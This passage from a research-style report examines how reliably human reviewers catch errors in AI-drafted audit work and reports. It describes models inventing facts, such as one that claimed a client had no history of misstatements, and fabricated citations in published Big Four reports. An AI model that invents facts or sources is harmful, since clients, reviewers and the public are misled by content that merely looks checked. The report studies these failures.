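Doctors' replies are an imperfect standard because busy doctors leave things out too. The comparison also shows only that omissions are common in the drafts, not how many of them physicians catch during review.

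*Testing Gen AI platforms* (ICAEW, 2025) describes an informal test on audit work that illustrates a more basic kind of omission. Helen Pierpoint, a technical manager at ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, asked Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 to plan parts of an audit of a fictional luxury retailer. The case included several warning signs: revenue had fallen while profit margins had improved, supposedly thanks to a new finance director, and many finance staff had left.

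Copilot produced its report in under 20 seconds and didn't list revenue recognition as a risk. International auditing standards require auditors to presume a risk of fraud in revenue, and this client's figures were a further reason to do so. None of the three models separated risks to the financial statements as a whole from risks to particular items in them. Auditors need to make this distinction because the two kinds of risk call for different responses.

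An experienced auditor would probably notice that revenue was missing, since the standards name it, but another error in the test is harder to spot. One model set performance materiality, the lower threshold that auditors use when planning their tests, at the level appropriate for a low-risk client. Its justification was that the client had "no significant history of misstatements", although Pierpoint had given the models no information about earlier misstatements. It also did not account for the possibility that a new finance director and high staff turnover might mean weak controls.

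Here the fabricated and omitted content reinforce each other. The reviewer could delete the invented history and think the passage was now sound, but the threshold would still be too high because nobody had considered the new director and the staff turnover.

The test involved one person, one invented company and models that newer versions have replaced. It had no reviewers, so it gives examples of what auditors may need to catch but no estimate of how often they would catch it.

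### Does using AI make auditors think less later?

The trials of physicians test whether people accept a model's mistakes. Holmstrom and Peters ask whether using a model also affects later work. When they wrote their proposal, they knew of no evidence on how generative AI affects the quality of auditors' judgments.

In their first planned experiment, junior auditors work on a client's loan losses. Some do the analysis themselves, while others watch as a ChatGPT-style system does most of it, and they only record the result. Both groups spend the same time on the task. The auditors then answer questions about three needs that, in the theory behind the experiment, keep people motivated: control over their work, a feeling of competence and connection to other people. AI could reduce all three if auditors make fewer decisions, learn less and consult colleagues less often.

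In the second experiment, more senior auditors do the same task and then assess another client's loan-loss estimate without AI. Some problems in the new case are obvious from a single fact, while others can be found only by connecting several facts, such as a property's type and location. The software records how long auditors spend on each piece of information. Auditors who have lost motivation should find fewer of the problems that require connecting facts.

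Before this later task, half of the auditors rank reasons why people enjoy their work, and the rest rank something unrelated. The first ranking is meant to restore motivation. If loss of motivation is the cause, it should do more for auditors who used AI than for those who didn't.

This part of the design is important because auditors who did the first task themselves have just practised judging loan losses, which could improve their later work even if their motivation stayed the same. Holmstrom and Peters plan to use different information in the two tasks, but some skills may still carry over.

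The proposal contains only predictions so far, with a recruitment target of 120 auditors for each experiment. Even a clear result would not show how well auditors catch AI mistakes, because the AI in the planned task can do the work without human help and leaves them no mistakes to find. If the predictions are right, a firm could review its AI drafts perfectly and still get worse judgments in parts of the audit done without AI.

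### Fabricated sources in published reports

Some public examples of failure come from the Big Four firms. In May 2026, GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text and checking citations, published *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation of a 44-page EY Canada report on fraud in loyalty schemes. The report named two partners and a senior manager as its authors. According to GPTZero, almost all of the web addresses in the report's list of sources were broken or fake, and more than half of the titles didn't match any real source. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026) reports that GPTZero counted 16 faulty references out of 27.

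A reviewer could have exposed many of these by clicking on the links. The report's citation of a nonexistent McKinsey study would have been harder to catch. GPTZero found the same invented study in a blog post published six months earlier, and someone who searched for the title could have found that post and taken it as confirmation that the study was real.

EY Canada removed the report. The firm said that it takes the accuracy of its publications seriously and that the report was unrelated to any client work, according to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*.

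In June, GPTZero checked the 45 citations in a KPMG report about businesses using AI agents. It judged that only five accurately pointed to real sources (GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* on KPMG lists all 45). Most of the citations, 28 in all, had wrong titles, authors or other details but seemed to refer to something real. The remaining 12 were too vague to trace.

Distorted citations are harder to check because a search for the title turns up a similar page, which the reviewer then has to read. For example, KPMG's report cited a Japanese railway's 2019 press release to support claims about the railway's use of AI agents, but the press release doesn't mention AI. The *Financial Times* confirmed the errors, and organisations named in the report disputed its claims about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*.

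KPMG withdrew the report and promised to investigate. Its spokesperson said that staff should follow its guidelines on AI, "including human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources" (quoted in Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI*). So the firm already expected people to make the check that would have caught these errors, but GPTZero suspects that nobody did. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), the extent of AI's involvement remains unconfirmed.

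The other two Big Four firms have had similar problems. PwC published reports on the Middle East with made-up sources, including a web address ending in "chatgpt.com" (Constantin, 2026, *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*). Deloitte cited fake studies under the names of real researchers in a health report for a Canadian provincial government (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). The Deloitte case is more serious than EY's or KPMG's because a government had paid for the work.

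The evidence on lawyers is also mostly about failures. Between January 2024 and mid-April 2026, Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions, according to National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis*. Some came from people representing themselves, who may not have known how to check a legal source. Expert reviewers can miss invented sources too. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that papers accepted by the conference contained more than 100 AI-invented citations.

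These cases prove that a firm's review procedures can fail, but not how often they do, because nobody outside the firms knows how many fabricated citations reviewers removed before publication. The public would see 50 fabricated citations whether reviewers caught 99% of 5,000 or half of 100. It also can't tell whether a reviewer missed an error or never checked for it.

GPTZero searched consulting firms' reports for suspicious citations and published its most striking finds, which are also advertising for its product. Its evidence about each citation is still good, because anyone can look for the source. But we can't use the share of bad citations in these reports to estimate the share in a typical report, because these weren't a random sample either.

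All of these scandals involve fabricated content. An outsider can show that a cited study doesn't exist, but usually can't show that a report left out an important fact from a client's private files. The lack of public cases about omissions is therefore not evidence that omissions are rare.

### What audit rules ask of reviewers

US audit rules already require human review, even if a model wrote the first draft. The PCAOB's requirements on documentation, contrary evidence and professional scepticism apply to the whole audit, including memos drafted by a model. They don't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must be able to find.

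In October 2026 the AICPA issued a practice aid on AI in financial statement audits, which covers both clients' use of AI in their reporting and auditors' use of it in their own work (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Practice Aid Provides Guidance to Auditors on AI Use*). The AICPA warns in it that AI can distort evidence and judgments unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and scepticism (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). A practice aid is advice, so departing from it doesn't necessarily break a rule.

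Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance in November on how firms can remain independent of their clients when they use AI and other technology (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). Independence does not ensure accuracy, since an auditor with no ties to a client can still overlook an invented figure in a draft.

Hood (2026) reports in *PCAOB's Logothetis* that the PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job. People must do the rest, including deciding whether to trust the AI's part. An inspector can see from a signed workpaper who made that decision. To find out how often such decisions are right, the firm would have to give its reviewers drafts with known errors, as Biro did, and keep the results.

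## Which findings carry over to language models, and which do not?

Until a firm has tested its own reviewers like this, it has to rely largely on experiments with older decision aids. Those experiments are useful only if their results were right and language models don't differ from the older aids in ways that would change the results.

### How sound is the old evidence?

Many of the experiments were small. Ballou's groups had about 20 people each, and some of Septiari and Goedono's had only 12. If a feature improves judgments by half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium-sized effect, an experiment with 20 people in each of two groups would detect it (p < 0.05, two-tailed) only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 64 people per group.

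Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 20 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.5 standard deviations, every experiment that found a significant difference in the right direction would overstate it by at least 28%.

Researchers can make this worse by trying several analyses and reporting the one that works, a practice called p-hacking. *P-hacking in Experimental Accounting Studies* (Chang, Gao and Li, 2018) examines 2,404 p-values from 240 articles in three leading accounting journals. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and 0.05 is the usual limit for significance. Values of 0.05 were more common than 0.04 or 0.03, and values of 0.06 were rarer than 0.07. Chang and colleagues estimate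 that there should have been 23% fewer values of 0.05. They found no similar jump in accounting studies that used existing data, but cite another paper that found a jump in audit experiments.

This pattern can't show which results are false, but it is a reason to put less weight on those that barely pass the significance threshold. Wood's finding about irrelevant details and checklists barely passed, and the effect of Bonner and Majors' instruction fell short of the threshold on its key test.

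Some of the researchers used one-tailed tests, which halve the p-value when the result is in the predicted direction. Hales (2024), in *One-tailed tests*, defends such tests only when they are preregistered, meaning that researchers commit to the test before seeing the data. Without that commitment, a researcher who finds the opposite result can change the prediction, which can raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to 10%. Preregistration was rare when researchers ran most of the experiments on auditors. It would suit such experiments well because, as *The elephant in the room* points out, the data from a randomised experiment don't yet exist when researchers register their plan.

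The cases were also hypothetical, so mistakes had no consequences for clients or for participants' careers. The cases usually contained far more errors than a good draft would, which may have kept participants alert. These experiments could therefore overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch at work.

Some experiments used students in place of professionals, and there is no simple way to adjust for the difference. Listing a test's weaknesses made experienced auditors more critical of it but had no such effect on students. Having to justify a judgment removed a bias in MBA students that the auditors in Kennedy's experiment didn't have. Student results are probably most informative about lapses of attention, such as assuming all is well because an alarm hasn't gone off, and least informative about tasks that depend on knowledge. This weakens the evidence on omissions, because the clearest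 experiment on restrictive aids tested students.

The greatest limitation in using these experiments to predict how well people review AI output is that many measured reliance instead of accuracy. *Man Versus Machine* and the Ye and Johnson experiment on explanations can help predict whether people will follow a language model, but not whether they will follow it only when they should. The experiments on prefilled ratings and planted errors deserve more weight because the researchers could compare people's answers with a benchmark.

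### Which results have held up?

Few of the findings have a close replication. The best-replicated one is that supervisors give lower ratings to auditors whose justified investigations find nothing. Brazel and colleagues reproduced this effect in three separate studies while trying unsuccessfully to eliminate it.

The sampling experiments of 1990 and 2001 and Farewell's recordings of individual auditors all provide evidence of working backward. Farewell reused the earlier case, so the result may depend partly on it. Two experiments found that prefilled ratings make auditors worse at assessing risks that have changed, but Bonner and Majors worked on both, so the experiments are not fully independent. Harding and Trotman extended Ramsay's finding about who catches which errors to a different pair of ranks, which is stronger evidence than repeating it with the same ranks would have been.

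Other results have less direct support, from experiments that tested a similar idea in different ways. For example, several found that auditors lean toward a superior's known view. The evidence for some findings is mixed. Fraud checklists lowered suspicion in two experiments but raised it in part of a third. A later experiment also did not support the earlier finding that the risk of a lawsuit makes auditors rely on aids more.

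Replication research in other fields suggests caution about findings tested only once. Replication Index cites a 2026 study by Tyner and colleagues in which only about half of originally significant claims replicated. In an earlier project on 100 psychology experiments, described by Chang and colleagues, the average effect in the replications was half the original size. If the effect of prefilling shrank by as much, it would lower auditors' accuracy on changed risks by about 8 percentage points instead of 17, a loss that should still matter to a firm.

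### Which studies did the Hunton retractions remove?

In November 2012 *The Accounting Review* withdrew an experiment by Hunton and Gold (2010) on how audit teams should discuss fraud risk. It supposedly involved 2,614 auditors working on 150 real clients, far more than any other audit experiment described above. James Hunton, who had been among the most highly ranked accounting researchers in the United States, resigned from Bentley University a month later.

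Bentley's investigators found many summary spreadsheets but no completed questionnaires or other original data, according to Accounting Today's *American Accounting Association Retracts Articles By Professor Accused of Misconduct*. They asked the accounting firms that might have taken part, and none found any evidence that they had worked with Hunton or supplied the data. According to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015), the university concluded in 2014 that Hunton had fabricated data in two papers and may have destroyed evidence.

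Journals then asked co-authors to show that the data behind other papers were real. In *Retraction of articles related to James E. Hunton*, the American Accounting Association announced that it was retracting 25 articles and a section of another, partly because the co-authors couldn't do so. It found no evidence that they had known about the misconduct. Hunton's lawyer said that the data for one paper in another journal were valid, but that nobody could verify them because the firm that supplied them no longer existed. Retraction Watch later counted 37 retractions in total.

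One of the retracted papers, *Decision Aid Reliance* (Hunton, Arnold and Reck, 2010), is directly about decision aids. It reported on a year of earnings forecasts by analysts at a large mutual fund company, who could consult an aid if they wished. The paper reported that abler analysts relied on the aid more, contrary to the theory of technology dominance, and that analysts who relied heavily on the aid made accurate forecasts whether or not the aid was accurate.

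The journal's editors found "no credible evidence" that the data were valid, according to the notice quoted in Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 33rd retraction* (2016). Neither finding can therefore be used as evidence, including the reassuring one about accuracy. The theory doesn't depend on this paper. Vicky Arnold, who helped develop the theory, was a co-author of the paper, but the editors found no evidence of misconduct by Hunton's co-authors.

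The retraction leaves a gap in the evidence, because the paper appeared to cover a year of professionals using an aid in their own jobs. Most of the remaining experiments last an hour or two, so they can't show how reliance changes as people get used to a tool.

Martin lists the retractions in three of the association's journals by title, in *The Accounting Review 2015* and in similar lists for *Accounting Horizons* and the *Journal of Information Systems*. None of the other experiments described above appears in these lists; the closest titles concern continuous monitoring and auditors' sampling practices. Gomaa, Hunton and Rose's experiment on lawsuits isn't listed either, but a paper can go unretracted without anyone having confirmed its data, so that experiment should be given no weight until someone else reproduces it.

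A retraction can also weaken other papers that relied on the retracted findings. Meckfessel and Moehrle (2017) call this a second-order effect in *Self-regulation of the academic accounting literature*. The effect should be small for the retracted paper on decision aids, which had only four citations by early 2016, including one from its own retraction notice.

### One number or a hundred statements

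Sutton and colleagues argue that modern systems represent knowledge differently from the expert systems of the 1980s but serve the same purpose of making scarce expertise more widely available. If that purpose is what matters, the old findings should carry over, because a person who lacks time or knowledge has much the same reasons to accept an answer from a language model as from a formula.

The form of the answer also matters. An auditor can move an estimate partway toward a decision aid's, which a reviewer can't do with a sentence. A memo may contain 100 statements. If each independently has a 4% chance of being false, the chance that all 100 are true is less than 2%. Accepting the whole memo would then almost always mean accepting an error, and rejecting it would discard mostly correct statements.

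Omissions are also harder to learn to anticipate in open text. A formula that uses three financial ratios always leaves out lawsuits, and an auditor who knows this can look for them separately. A language model may mention a lawsuit in one memo and leave out a similar one in the next, so the reviewer can't learn a fixed list of what is missing. Experiments in which people knew an aid's limits therefore probably understate how hard it is to find omissions in AI text.

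The auditor experiments can't show whether fluent wording makes people less careful, because most of the aids produced numbers, ratings or short fixed explanations. To test this, researchers could give reviewers the same false statements in polished and awkward prose. If reviewers caught as many in the polished version as in the awkward one, fluency would not be a reason to doubt that the auditor findings apply to language models.

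### How often do models guess?

In the experiments, an aid's accuracy stayed constant, and researchers could tell participants that it was right eight times in ten. A language model's reliability depends on the subject and the settings, and can change whenever the firm switches models.

AA-Omniscience, a test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. When the test launched in November 2025, only 4 of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026 the best score was 44. A reviewer who learned in 2025 how far to trust AI would have been relying on outdated experience within a year.

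Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, which it calls the hallucination rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. It includes those it answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined to answer.

| Model and setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
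| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

The guessing rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer, rather than no answer or a partial one. A rate of 59% therefore does not mean that 59% of the model's statements are false. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. At a guessing rate of 59%, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and leave about 16 unanswered or partly answered. At 11%, it would give about 4 wrong answers and leave about 36 unanswered or partly answered. A reviewer would have more fabricated content to find at the higher rate, but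 fewer gaps.

A model can also answer more questions correctly than its competitors and still guess often on the rest. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy on the test, 67%, and an overall score of 43. It must therefore have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 73% of those it didn't get right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guessing rate at the time, 1%. A model can achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly, even if it can answer very few.

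These rates come from questions that test what a model has learned, whereas a model summarising a lease is given the document, so they don't predict performance on a lease summary or an audit memo. They do show that two leading models can differ more than tenfold in how they handle not knowing something. Results from reviewers using one model may therefore not hold for another, even if both are equally accurate overall.

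### Errors that a source can expose

Most of the older decision aids gave answers that nobody could check at the time. Someone reviewing an AI draft can often look up the source, so findings about mechanical errors should be more relevant to fabricated citations than findings about difficult estimates.

This is the main reason to expect people to do better with language models than they did with older decision aids. But CORA's users still abandoned some correct answers after looking at its sources. The advantage is also smaller for omissions, because a link beside a sentence takes the reviewer only to material the model used.

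Arnold and Sutton described the intelligent systems of the 1990s as an "electronic colleague". Language models fit that description better than those systems did, because a reviewer can ask them for a missing calculation or challenge their conclusions.

Unlike an expert system's trace, a language model's account of its own reasoning can contain new fabrications, so the value of questioning the model depends on what the reviewer asks. Asking "Are you sure?" may only produce a more confident version of the same mistake, but asking which clause supports a claim produces an answer that the reviewer can check in the lease.

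A language model's explanations are more likely to increase reviewers' acceptance of its output, as the older experiments found with decision aids, than to improve reviewers' accuracy. There would be good reason to revise this view if reviewers who could question the model caught more planted errors than reviewers who had the same draft and sources but no chat.

### Better models and less checking

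Reviewers will probably check less as models improve, either because they find fewer errors or because their firm allows less time. The effect on the final document is simple to calculate:

errors left = errors in the draft × (1 − share checked × share caught when checked)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a draft contains 100 statements, 4 of them fabricated. If the reviewer checks half of the statements and catches 90% of the fabrications in that half, then on average 4 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = 2.2 fabrications remain.

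A new model then halves the fabrications to 2. If the reviewer responds by checking only a fifth of the statements, 2 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9), or 1.64, remain. The final document is still better than before, but only 1.1 would have remained if the reviewer had kept checking at the old rate, so the reduced checking loses about half of the possible improvement.

Suppose the draft also omits 4 points that it should contain. The reviewer compares half of the source material with the draft and notices 60% of the missing points in that half, which leaves 2.8 unnoticed. The new model halves the number of missing points too, and the reviewer again cuts the comparison to a fifth.

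| Invented scenario | Fabrications left | Missing points left |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, half checked | 2.20 | 2.80 |
| New model, half checked | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| New model, a fifth checked | 1.64 | 1.76 |

In this example, the new model is so much better that fewer errors would remain than before even with no checking. A smaller improvement might not be enough. If checking falls from half to a fifth, the model has to produce about 33% fewer fabrications to keep the final number the same. It has to reduce missing points by only about 21%, because the reviewer was already catching fewer of them, so less checking lets fewer additional ones through.

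A new model could also fabricate less by leaving out whatever it can't confirm. Suppose it halves the fabrications to 2 but increases the missing points from 4 to 5, and the reviewer checks only a fifth. Then 1.64 fabrications and 4.4 missing points remain, or about 6 errors compared with 5 under the old model, but a firm that counted only fabrications would think its documents had improved.

The formula assumes that reviewers are equally likely to check true and fabricated statements. If reviewers mostly check statements they dislike, and most of the fabrications are ones they like, they might check half of the memo but only a quarter of its fabrications. With the old model, 3.1 of the 4 fabrications would then remain instead of 2.2.

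### How well does each finding transfer?

The grades in the table apply to the direction of an effect, not its size. "Strong" means a firm should expect the same pattern with AI drafts unless its own tests show otherwise. "Conditional" means the pattern should appear only in certain circumstances. "Weak" means the finding is too uncertain to justify a policy.

| Finding | Grade | Reason | What would overturn the grade |
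|---|---|---|---|
| People keep wrong answers that are already on the page | Strong | Two audit experiments measured accuracy, and physicians missed most planted errors in AI drafts | Reviewers who start from an AI draft leave no more false statements than people who write from the sources |
| Supervisors penalise justified checks that find nothing | Strong | The result replicated, and it depends on supervisors more than on the tool | Supervisors rate the same check of an AI draft equally whether or not it finds an error |
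| People check welcome results less | Conditional | The reviewer must have a preferred answer | Reviewers catch equal shares of welcome and unwelcome fabrications that are equally easy to check |
| People adjust an aid's inputs to get the answer they want | Conditional | The evidence comes from one sampling formula, and the user must have an answer in mind | Logs show that people rephrase prompts just as often after answers they like |
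| People overlook what an aid leaves out | Conditional | The clearest test used students, and the reviewer's knowledge matters | Reviewers with a summary find as many unusual missing points as people who have only the source |
| Accountability improves checking | Conditional | It should help where effort is lacking, but not where knowledge is | Reviewers who must show their sources catch no more fabricated citations than those who need not |
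| Experienced people resist wrong advice better | Conditional | They must know the subject, and they can still reject good advice | Specialists accept as many planted errors in their own field as novices do |
| Auditors discount AI more than human specialists | Weak | The key result is fragile, and few participants had used AI in audits | Auditors who use AI daily repeatedly give identical work less weight when it has an AI label |
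| Fear of lawsuits increases reliance | Weak | One experiment has suspect data, and the others disagree | Several new experiments find that a higher risk of being sued makes reviewers accept more planted errors |
| Long use of an aid erodes skill | Weak | Most of the evidence compares different people or covers one organisation | Juniors randomly assigned to draft with AI for several years review worse unaided than those who drafted by hand |

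A weak grade doesn't mean the effect is unlikely. Losing skill could be among the most serious consequences of AI drafting, and a firm may reasonably take precautions that require little time or money before there is good evidence.

The grade for omissions would be the easiest to settle. Physicians in Biro's study had only 80 chances to catch an error. To distinguish a detection rate of 30% from one of 40%, researchers would need roughly 350 chances each for fabrications and omissions. Twenty reviewers could provide these if each reviewed drafts containing 18 planted fabrications and 18 planted omissions. In practice, researchers would need somewhat more, because some reviewers tend to catch many more errors than others. The drafts would also have to contain many sound statements, or the reviewers would soon learn to expect an error on every page.
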